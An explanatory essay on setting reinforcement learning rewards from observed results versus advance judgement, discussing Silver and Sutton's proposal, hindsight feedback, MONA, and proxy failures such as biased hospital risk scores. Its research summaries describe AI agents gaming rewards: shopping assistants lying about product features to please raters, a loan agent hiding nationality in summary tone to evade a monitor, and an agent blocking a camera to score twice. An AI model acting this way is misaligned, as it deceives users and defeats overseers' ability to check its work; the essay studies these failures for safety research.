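# Setting an AI's reward from observed results or from designers' advance judgement

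## What a reward is and the two ways of setting it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a number called its reward. People can set the reward by judging the program's behaviour before its results are known, or by measuring those results. In April 2025 David Silver and Richard Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argued that AI research had come to rely too much on advance judgement, and that the next generation of systems should learn from measured results.

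Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, according to Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. Silver, Sutton's former doctoral student, led Google DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Their essay is a preprint of a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*. *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) covered the essay for the technology press on 24 April.

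### Learning from a number

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on. The agent takes an action, such as moving a chess piece or recommending a lesson. The environment changes, and the agent observes part of the change and receives a reward. Over many rounds, it shifts towards actions that tend to lead to high rewards. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, likens this to operant conditioning in psychology and describes the reward as one "that the person training the model establishes". Sutton's lecture slides, *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, define it from the agent's side as "a special scalar part of the sensation" (a scalar is a single number). The two descriptions are compatible because the agent receives the reward along with everything else it senses, and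 a person outside the agent chose what would produce it.

The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to what happened. In chess, it gives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The rules of chess already determine who has won, so the programmer has almost nothing to decide. Silver and Sutton call tasks like this "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards", and much of reinforcement learning's success has come on such problems, from backgammon to the video game StarCraft II. Most of what people want help with has no predefined reward. For example, there is no established rule for how many points a month of better sleep should earn, or how to weigh it against a month of harder exercise.

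Rewards also tend to come late. A tutoring agent may give lessons for ten weeks before its student sits an exam, and in week three it needs some idea of whether things are going well. For this it learns a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come from a given situation. In symbols,

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where s is the present situation, the r's are the rewards that follow, E means the average over the ways things might go, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The agent does not have to wait for the exam to improve the estimate. After each step it compares V(s) with r + γV(s′), the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the new situation s′, and moves the old estimate towards the new sum. Suppose γ is 1, the agent expected an exam mark of 70 in week three, and after a conversation lesson it expects 74. No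 reward has arrived yet, but the agent revises the week-three figure upwards and becomes more likely to give such a lesson again. Sutton published this method, temporal-difference learning, in 1988.

The value function lets an agent accept less reward now in exchange for more later. Because it estimates future reward, any flaw in the reward function also distorts its estimates. If the exam is a poor test of Spanish, the agent's estimate of each lesson's value will be skewed in the same direction from the first week on.

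The student's goal of speaking Spanish is the intended objective. The exam mark is a proxy reward, the rule the agent learns from, which stands in for that objective. If the agent finds that drilling thirty stock phrases raises marks faster than conversation does, it will drill the phrases, and the student will pass the exam but still struggle to order lunch in Madrid. This is called reward hacking, or specification gaming: the agent earns a high reward in a way that whoever set the reward did not want. The learning process has not malfunctioned, because the agent was rewarded for raising marks and learned to raise them.

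For some tasks nobody can write even a proxy by hand. What formula would pick out a good summary of a legal document? The usual answer for language models has been reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters look at two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Engineers then fit a second neural network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r such that the difference between two scores predicts the raters' choice:

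P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to choose either one, and if answer A scores two points higher, they should choose it about 88% of the time. The language model then trains against these scores, which the reward model can produce for any number of answers that no rater saw. The scores approximate what raters would choose, which in turn approximates what the user needs.

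Silver and Sutton credit RLHF with rapid progress, and write that it "side-stepped the need for value functions" by replacing the machine's estimates with the judgement of human experts. A rater who reads a piece of medical advice and approves of it is guessing how the advice will turn out, which is what a value function does. But an agent with a value function updates its estimate when the results come in, whereas a rater in ordinary RLHF isn't shown what happened to the patient.

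### Prejudgement and grounded rewards

They call the rater's guess prejudgement. An expert observes the agent's action and decides whether it is good, or picks the best of several, and does so "in absence of their consequences". In their examples, an expert judges a health agent's advice, an educational assistant's teaching, or a scientific agent's proposed experiment. Their main objection is that this limits the agent's capability, because it cannot learn to do better than what its raters can recognise as good.

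The alternative is a grounded reward, which they define as "signals that arise from the environment itself". They offer four illustrations:

- A health assistant could learn from some combination of the user's resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels.
- An assistant that teaches a language could learn from exam results.
- A scientific agent with the goal of reducing global warming might use measurements of carbon dioxide.
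- An agent in search of a stronger material could use tensile strength (how much pull the material bears before it breaks) or Young's modulus (how stiff it is).

They go on to list dozens of further candidates, among them profit, error rates, crop yields, energy consumption and likes.

Silver and Sutton allow people, as well as instruments, to supply grounded rewards. A user who reports whether a cake was tasty, how tired a workout left them or how bad a headache is gives a grounded reward, because the report comes after the cake, workout or medicine and describes its effect. A pastry chef who predicts from the recipe that the cake will be good is prejudging it. A footnote adds that experience and human data "are not exact opposites". For example, a dog learns entirely from experience, and people are part of what it experiences.

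The materials example also blurs the definition, because its strength measurements come from a simulator. The simulator is a program somebody wrote to predict the properties of a material that may not exist yet, so one could fairly call its output prejudgement by software. Sutton himself has little faith in simulators. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast episode from the venture investor Sequoia, he said that compared with the complexity of the real world, "any simulation of it is microscopic". His colleague Khurram Javed added that a simulator built by people improves only when people notice what is wrong with it. On that view, a simulated tensile strength is grounded only to the extent that people keep checking it against real samples.

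The evidence for the proposal varies by domain. It is strong in mathematics, where AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Programming agents also learn from the results of running their code. In both cases a machine can easily check the result, and people broadly agree on what a correct one is. The health, teaching and climate examples describe what an agent could do, and Silver and Sutton report no trained system for any of them.

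Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argued in 2021 that pursuing a single reward well enough in a rich environment might be enough to produce broad intelligence, since even a simple goal can demand many skills. But Silver and Sutton concede that an agent pursuing one fixed signal may not do what a particular user asks. They suggest a reward function that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal and changes with the user's feedback.

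### Three questions inside one contrast

The contrast between "prejudgement" and "grounded" combines at least three questions with separate answers: who writes the reward rule, whether the rule scores the agent's actions or their results, and whether anyone's judgement of good and bad comes before or after the results. So, as the cake example showed, the two terms are not opposite ends of a single scale running from human opinion to the world.

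The table sorts five common sources of reward by these questions. A hand-written bonus is extra reward that a programmer attaches to a step toward a goal, such as a few points each time a robot lifts its foot. Unit tests are short programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with what the programmer expected.

| Source of reward | Who writes the rule | What the rule scores | When someone judges what is good |
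|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written bonus | The designer | Usually the action | Before the result |
| Expert ratings | Engineers, who fit a reward model to the experts' verdicts | The action | Before the result |
| Unit tests | The programmer who writes the tests | The result of running the code | Before the result, in choosing the expected output |
| User reports | The designer, who chooses the question and the scale | The result, as the user experienced it | After the result |
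| Sensor readings | The designer, who chooses the sensor, the target and the weights | The result | Before the result, in choosing the target |

Silver and Sutton classify rewards as prejudged or grounded according to the third column. Unit tests, user reports and sensor readings all score results, so they count as grounded.

The last column divides the rows differently. User reports are the only case in which a person looks at what happened and then says whether it was good. A heart-rate monitor also takes its measurement afterwards, but the designer decided in advance that a lower resting heart rate was better, and nobody has to ask later whether this user is healthier. A drug that slows the heart would satisfy the designer's rule as well as a month of running. So a reward based on a sensor reading can be fully grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense and still depend on a judgement that someone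 made before seeing the consequences.

Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on a judgement made before the results are known, and it matters little whether the judge is an expert. A doctor who rates a health agent's advice six months later, using the patient's records, is scoring results and would be giving a grounded reward.

The rows differ least in the second column, because in every row somebody writes the rule in advance. Somebody sets the size of the bonus, the question the raters work from, the expected outputs of the tests, and the weights in the formula applied to the sensor's readings. User reports also depend on advance decisions. A designer has chosen to ask whether the cake was tasty rather than whether the user was glad to have eaten it, and to ask straight after the last bite rather than the next morning. When a reward function adapts to feedback, somebody must still choose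 which feedback it adapts to.

Grounding reduces how much the rule's author has to foresee. To rate a cake recipe well, a chef needs to know what people enjoy and how the ingredients will behave in the oven. Someone eating the cake can judge it without knowing anything about baking. Similarly, a designer who rewards a low resting heart rate does not need to know whether a gym or a podcast about exercise will lower it, since the agent can try both and measure the difference with a monitor. This helps substantially in any task where experts are poor at predicting what works. But the designer still has to decide that heart rate is the right thing to reward. An objector can therefore accept everything Silver and Sutton say about the weakness of advance ratings and still hold that designers face the old problem of specifying what they want, now for results instead of actions.

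Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company committed to reinforcement learning. Kahn reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Sutton left the startup Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with Javed. According to Constantin, the lab wants to build an agent that learns continuously while it runs and uses about as much power as a human brain, roughly 20 watts.

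If a person fixes the rule beforehand under both methods, how much of the reward can be set from observed results, what must the designer still decide, and when does a measured reward fail?

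## Judging an action beforehand or waiting for its result

A designer can score an action when the agent proposes it or wait until its effects appear. Waiting gives the agent credit for good ideas that raters would have rejected. Scoring in advance lets raters withhold reward from plans they don't understand, some of which would have scored well for bad reasons. Two papers from January 2025 tested these options and reached opposite conclusions about which is better.

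### What raters fail to appreciate

Silver and Sutton write that relying on prejudgement "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". If an agent finds something better than its raters can recognise, they give it a low rating, and training makes the agent less likely to try it again. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on the expert answers of 5,000 years ago. It might have explained a physical problem by the spirits inhabiting things. People got past such explanations by running experiments, but an agent that needed the approval of experts at the time could not have done the same.

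AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with the result of each game as its reward. It found new strategies in both games, and human players have since changed how they play. Its predecessor AlphaGo shows the difference between judging a move beforehand and waiting for its result more clearly, because people's first reactions are on record. In the second game of its match against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's Move 37 looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised it as brilliant only after the game. A panel of professionals scoring each move as it was played would probably have penalised it.

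So in at least one difficult domain, results were a better guide than expert opinion. But Go has features that most tasks lack. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, attributes the quality of Move 37 to the fact that the reward in Go is perfectly specified, since a win counts as a win however strange the moves that led to it. Where the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy with a high score may be a good one that no human had found, or a bad one that took the agent into situations where the reward no longer matches what people want. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that overseers can always tell which it is. Go also differs from most tasks in that AlphaZero could lose any number of games without hurting anyone.

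The ceiling may also be higher than "impenetrable" suggests. People can often recognise a good plan they could not have devised, so an agent trained on their ratings can outperform them. How much the ceiling limits the agent depends on the task.

### A shop where the customer finds out later

Another weakness of raters, unrelated to their expertise, is that the agent can influence what they expect. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with shopping assistants.

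They begin with the customer's utility, which adds up how well things go for the customer after the conversation ends:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), for t from k to k + N

Here k is the moment the conversation ends, N is how far beyond it the sum runs, s is the state of the world, a is what the customer does, and r measures how good that is for someone with this customer's preferences. As before, γ discounts later rewards. Liang and colleagues then define two estimates of U:

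- The foresight value is the average of U over the states of the world that the customer believes possible when the conversation ends.
- The hindsight value is the average of U over the states that a world model considers likely. A world model is a program that predicts what will happen.

The assistant's words have just shaped the customer's beliefs, so it can raise the foresight value either by helping the customer choose well or by making the customer more optimistic. Optimism alone does not raise the hindsight value, provided the experimenters keep the conversation out of the world model's input. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model should therefore help, because its errors do not depend on what the assistant said and the assistant gains nothing by distorting the facts.

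Their simulated shop sells ten kinds of product. In each conversation a customer considers three options, each with a price and eight features. The assistant can see the full list of features, though it marks some as unspecified. The customer cannot see the list and has to ask. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture), and in some versions also wants the lowest price. At the end the customer buys one option or leaves. The experimenters score the result as follows:

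- 0 if the customer buys nothing.
- −1 if the purchase fails the requirement.
- Otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid.

The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small language models from Meta. The larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, predicted the outcomes and acted as judge. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons, in which the judge dealt with two shops and picked the one with the better service. Under immediate feedback, the judge picked before learning how the purchase had turned out, whereas under "partial hindsight" it first learned whether the item it had bought met the requirement.

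The team trained the assistants on these choices by two methods. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, trains the assistant against a reward model, as in ordinary RLHF. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the reward model and adjusts the assistant directly, so that the answers the judge preferred become more probable than the ones it rejected. For Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the results were:

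| Training method | Feedback | Customer satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, since no other outcome scores below zero. Hindsight raised utility to 0.18, which is still poor for a shop assistant that can see the product list. Prediction quality mattered less than one might expect, since PPO still reached a utility of 0.12 when the small assistant model replaced the large one as world model. Simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

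Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and one trained with hindsight, on 200 people, who shopped in ten scenarios and rated the service from 1 to 5. Right after the conversation, the ratings were almost equal, at 3.74 for the first assistant and 3.69 for the second, so a company that collected only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second, honest assistant. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. The first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. True utility was −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second. The regret rate, measured by whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

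These participants spent none of their own money, and their ratings were not used in training. To check the simulated judge, the team asked 30 people about each of ten training scenarios. The judge agreed with the majority's choice of shop in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time.

### One television, rated twice

One of the paper's examples shows how the timing changes the reward. A customer needs an 8K television and wants the cheapest one. Options A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438 respectively. Option B costs $1,010, but its resolution isn't listed. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claims that B also has 8K, and the customer buys it. The assistant trained with hindsight recommends C.

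Let p be the customer's confidence that B has 8K. If it does, B is the cheapest suitable set and scores 1; if not, it scores −1. The customer's expected score for B is then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Suppose that an honest answer, "the list doesn't say", would leave p at 0.3. The expected score would be −0.4, and the customer would do better to buy nothing. If the false claim raises p to 0.95, the expected score rises to 0.9, although only the customer's belief has changed. A judge who has to choose between the two shops at this point will probably pick the first, because it seems to offer the same feature for $428 less.

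Now suppose the judge waits for the result. Liang and colleagues treat the claim about B as false, so B scores −1, while C scores 1,438/1,438, or 1. (A would have scored 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77.) A judge who learns that B fails the requirement has good reason to choose the second shop, and training then favours the assistant that told the truth.

Judging an action by its result can miss a better alternative, because the result doesn't show what a different action would have achieved. In the paper's example, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with hindsight calls the $950 one the only suitable option. The customer buys it and the racks adjust, so the outcome looks fine. The purchase scores only 770/950, or 0.81, on the experimenters' scale, but the customer never learns about the cheaper machine.

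All of these outcomes were also simulated, and the fact revealed later came from a product list that the experimenters had generated. The experimenters also chose the scale, on which an unsuitable television scores −1 at any price and buying nothing scores 0 even when a perfect option was available. Someone who badly needed a television that evening might rank those outcomes differently. The experiment still isolates timing well, because the shop and the judge stayed the same while the judge's knowledge changed.

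### Rewarding foresight on purpose

Farquhar and colleagues worry about a different failure, which they call multi-step reward hacking. The agent gets a high reward through an unwanted plan that needs at least two steps. Each step may look harmless to a rater. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such plans because it credits early steps with the rewards that come later.

Their remedy is to cut that link. MONA is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, an ordinary agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

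r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

where V is the value function, here without discounting. Under MONA it learns to maximise

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later on. In training, this works as follows:

1. The agent takes a step.
2. The overseer scores it, including its likely usefulness, without observing what it leads to.
3. The training program treats the step as a complete episode and adjusts the agent's behaviour there using that score alone.
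4. The agent goes on to the next step, which receives its own score.

The agent can still learn long plans, because the overseer can approve of a first step towards a distant goal. But the agent gets no extra reward for setting up a later benefit that the overseer has not foreseen.

In one of their tests, an agent built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarises a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. A second copy of the model, the monitor, penalises any hint of nationality in the summary, and this penalty serves as the overseer's approval. The decision earns +1 if it matches the correct label and −1 if it doesn't.

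The researchers rigged the labels. The applicant's cash flow points to the correct label 70% of the time, and nationality does so every time: Welsh applicants should get the loan and English ones should not. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The ordinary agent scored above 0.4, while its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of a possible 1. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it described a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the applicant had very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities across the data cut the ordinary agent's score sharply. The MONA agent, trained with the same rewards, scored about 0.4 and was unaffected by the swap.

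An accident in the study suggests that the monitor did not cause the ordinary agent to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's reward by mistake, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still didn't mention nationality and still encoded it in the tone. The researchers think the model was disinclined to discuss nationality from the start.

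Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the forecast as the source of approval. They passed each summary to a fixed model that made the loan decision, and scored the summary by the reward for that decision. The agent was still short-sighted, but the hacking returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the fixed model. They cite this result as evidence against hindsight simulation, which also scores an action by simulating what follows. For future systems that surpass human abilities, they recommend foresight feedback, along with other methods to deal with raters who are fooled in a single step.

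I find no contradiction between the two sets of results, because different things went wrong.

In the shop, a false claim in one conversation misled the rater, and MONA does not protect against a single step that fools its overseer. In the loan task, the results were accurate but rewarded the wrong method. The researchers preferred a score of 0.4 to a higher one because they considered it fairer, and waiting for loan outcomes would not have revealed that preference.

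The drawback of MONA is reduced capability. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would find the best possible behaviour if the overseer's forecasts were perfect, and that it does at least as well as an expert whose own value estimates supply the approval. With a real overseer, the agent misses good plans whose merits the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues concede that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to reach this way. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough.

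Overseers can improve their predictions, for instance by commissioning research or opening a prediction market, where traders bet on how an action will turn out. But traders who spotted the coded nationality would bet on a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. MONA becomes more like ordinary reinforcement learning as approval tracks achieved outcomes more closely.

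Nobody has yet shown that a realistic overseer is good enough. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used another of the original test environments, a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the released data, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect approval never cheated and did the job properly 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with simple classifiers that had to learn what to approve. His best run also showed no cheating, but the agent did the job only 11.9% of the time, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The study was a small pilot, mostly of single runs, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original.

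### Marking the steps or the answer

Researchers on mathematical reasoning had already compared two similar kinds of feedback. Outcome supervision scores the final answer, and process supervision scores each step of the working. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that outcome feedback produced correct answers with less labelling, but that sound working required feedback on the steps or something close to it. They recommended outcome feedback wherever a reliable and complete measure of success exists. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on up to 200 solutions per problem and found that step-level labels beat outcome labels at every amount of data, partly because checking only the answer passes solutions that reach it through faulty reasoning.

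These results are weaker evidence about advice on health or teaching than they may seem. A step in a proof is valid or invalid as soon as someone writes it down, so the person marking it doesn't have to predict what will happen later. Step-by-step scoring also doesn't produce MONA's effect by itself. The ordinary loan agent received a score at each step too, but it hacked the task because training also rewarded its summaries for the later decision.

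Much of the field then moved to training on outcome-based rewards that a program can verify, a shift that *Attention as a Compass* (2025) attributes to the success of the reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Step-level reward models are learned approximations, and *VeriGate* (2026) cites evidence that language models trained directly against them exploit their flaws without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes replacing learned judges with programmed checks on each step. It also notes that when an agent acts in the world, the correctness of a single action is often unclear, so researchers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. Such a score looks like process supervision, but MONA's rules exclude it because it depends on the result.

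The two kinds of feedback may also be less separate than the early comparisons implied. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict whether a solution is correct and is rewarded only for that prediction. As a by-product, it also gets better at spotting faulty steps. The argument for why this works relies on the validity of the steps determining the outcome, which is true for much of mathematics but not for the loan task, where a biased summary led to a correct label.

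### What the wait costs

Waiting supplies facts about effects, which no rater can be sure of beforehand. How long the wait must be depends on how far ahead the designer cares. Liang and colleagues show that after N steps of hindsight, the part of the utility still unseen can change a comparison by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. As a share of the largest possible difference in utility, this is γᴺ⁺¹. Suppose each step is a day. With γ at 0.9, the share drops to 11% after about three weeks. With γ at 0.99, it is still 81% at that point and takes about seven months to reach 11%. A designer who cares about a patient's health next year can't learn much from next week's readings. A value function can fill some of the gap with estimates, but it needs completed cases to learn from, and early on there are none.

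Waiting for results can also harm the people affected by the agent's mistakes. A doctor can reject a proposed dose before anyone takes it, but a reward based on the patient's recovery requires a patient to take the dose, and correcting the reward afterwards can't undo some harms. Liang and colleagues simulated their outcomes partly to avoid exposing real people to the consequences. When the result is someone's reaction, the agent may be able to influence that too, even after the fact.

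When an action takes few resources and is easy to undo, such as choosing a practice exercise, these drawbacks are small and a designer can reasonably base the reward on results. The case for judging first is stronger for a new drug regimen, even though some treatments as good as Move 37 will then go untried.

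## Choosing which results count

Even where waiting for results costs nothing, someone has to decide which results earn the agent reward and how much each is worth. When several results matter, the usual reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

Each m measures one result, such as hours of sleep, and each w is a weight, the number of points the agent earns per unit of that result. Critics of Silver and Sutton object that choosing every m and w brings back the problem of specifying what one wants.

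Giving the agent each result separately doesn't spare the designer from choosing weights, because a reinforcement learning agent maximises a single number. Sutton has long defended that restriction. His 2004 reward hypothesis, which Taha quotes in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, holds that all goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of one signal. If he is right, some reward function fits whatever a user wants, but the hypothesis provides no way to find it.

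### Two fitness plans

Silver and Sutton give no formula for combining heart rate, sleep and steps into a fitness reward. Suppose the assistant tries two plans for a month each and records how the user's averages change. The designer gives 1 point for each beat per minute that the resting heart rate drops and 1 point for each extra 1,000 steps a day, but has not decided between two weights for sleep.

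| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in resting heart rate | 6 beats | 2 beats |
| Change in nightly sleep | −0.2 hours | +0.7 hours |
| Extra daily steps | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Score at 10 points per hour of sleep | 6 − 2 + 4 = 8 | 2 + 7 + 1 = 10 |
| Score at 4 points per hour of sleep | 6 − 0.8 + 4 = 9.2 | 2 + 2.8 + 1 = 5.8 |

Plan B wins with the higher weight and plan A with the lower one. If an hour of sleep earns w points, A scores 10 − 0.2w and B scores 3 + 0.7w, so the two plans tie when w is about 7.8. Better sensors and another year of data would make the first three rows more precise, but would not help the designer decide whether w should be above or below 7.8.

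Data can settle the weights if the user cares about sleep and heart rate only because both affect how long people live. Medical studies could then estimate how much each contributes, and the weights would follow from the estimates. But the designer would have chosen length of life as the goal, and a user who mainly wants to stop feeling tired at work has a different goal.

Adding the measures up is also a choice. A weighted sum gives the same credit for going from five hours of sleep to six as for going from nine to ten. A designer who thinks the sixth hour matters more than the tenth has to replace the fixed weight with a curve and choose its shape.

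Neither score counts injuries. Suppose the risk of a knee injury is 15% under plan A and 2% under plan B, and the user would count an injury as a loss of 50 points. Counting injuries would then lower A's score by 7.5 points on average and B's by 1. With sleep at 4 points an hour, A would drop to 1.7 and B to 4.8, putting B ahead. Without this correction, an injury would lower the assistant's reward only because someone with a bad knee walks less, and the pain itself would have no effect.

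### Who makes the objection

The fullest published version of this problem is in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, an April 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton by Steven Byrnes, who works on how to make reinforcement learning agents want what their programmers intend. Byrnes asks what source code to put in the reward function so that the agent ends up supporting human well-being. He invites readers to propose an answer and promises to explain how an agent could exploit it.

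Byrnes pictures Silver and Sutton's adaptive reward function as a program that sets the weights on perhaps 100 real-world inputs, such as the user's body mass index, a company's profits and the number of Facebook likes. He calls the result "a 100-dimensional snake pit". A clever method for adjusting the weights is no use if every setting would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible. For example, he thinks a sufficiently capable agent rewarded for the user's fitness could score well by forcing the user to do cardio forever.

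Byrnes thinks that the designer still has to choose which results count, and that every available choice is bad, at least for an agent that can plan around people who try to switch it off or edit its goals. Such an agent would be much more capable than those of 2025, and he supports his claim by reasoning through cases, without experiments. He accepted that with the weaker agents of the time, programmers could watch what happened, change the reward and try again. He also thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, but that nobody knows what it is. One can reject his forecast and still accept the more modest objection, illustrated by the fitness example, that the designer has to choose.

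The blog essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) agrees with most of Silver and Sutton's programme but raises a modest objection by asking which observations should become rewards, and which signal should dominate when two conflict.

This difficulty closely resembles what economists call the principal–agent problem, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it can't fully observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects that problem to reward functions. An employer who pays by results has to decide which results to pay for, and employees respond to that decision.

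### Spending as a stand-in for illness

American hospitals made a choice of this kind. Many run programmes that give patients with complex health needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to predict who needs one. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores from one widely used product and the patients' later medical records.

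The software only made predictions, so it took no actions and did not learn from a reward. But its developers, like the designer of a reward, had to pick a measurable result to represent health need, and they picked the cost of the patient's care.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. Obermeyer and colleagues counted the active chronic conditions of Black and White patients to whom the software gave the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients 3.8, so Black patients were on average more ill than White patients rated as equally needy.

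To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by swapping healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients because of unequal access to care, and software that predicts spending will reproduce that gap. Black patients in the sample had 58% more chronic conditions per person than White patients (1.90 against 1.20) but cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540 a year). They made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits. Cost was a real result and the software predicted it well, so the trouble did not come from faulty measurement or prediction.

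The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of chronic conditions. This cut the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives the figure as 84%.

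Nobody could have found the 4.8 and the 3.8 without observing results. But the researchers found the error by comparing cost with a second measure, illness, which they had decided was closer to the programme's purpose. For a hospital that only wanted to reduce its spending, predicted cost would have been a sensible target, and the researchers would have found no mistake in the same records. The replacement measure, a simple count of illnesses, also involves a choice, because it gives high blood pressure and heart failure equal weight.

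### What happens to the results nobody listed

In the hospital example, developers used the wrong measure for what they cared about. A designer can also measure several of the right things perfectly but leave others out, as in the knee injury example. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows mathematically when such an omission does harm.

In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and the person's utility rises when any attribute does. The agent's reward depends on only some of them. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, so once those are fully used, increasing one attribute means decreasing another. The agent increases its reward in small steps until it can go no further, and nobody changes the reward function along the way.

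They illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The model represents users' limited attention by requiring that the squares of the four attributes add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designer rewards only revenue and engagement.

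Suppose that the site starts with little revenue and a contented community, and that no attribute can fall below zero. The agent could then take it through these stages:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Reward rises throughout. Utility rises at first, because revenue and engagement had been neglected, but then falls below its starting point. A designer who checked the site midway would have found it better than at any earlier point.

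Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its lowest possible value. For example, an agent rewarded for revenue but not for well-being would not settle while any well-being remained, because it could give up a little more of it and use the freed resources to increase revenue and thus its reward.

That final state may still be acceptable, for example if zero diversity means only a slightly dull website. Their main theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. For any level of utility, however low, fully optimizing the reward ends below that level if the attribute has enough room to fall. This holds for every incomplete reward exactly when, for any given level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that no attribute can rise or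 fall without limit while utility stays above a fixed level. The theorem's guarantee fails where unlimited gains in revenue could make up for any loss of well-being.

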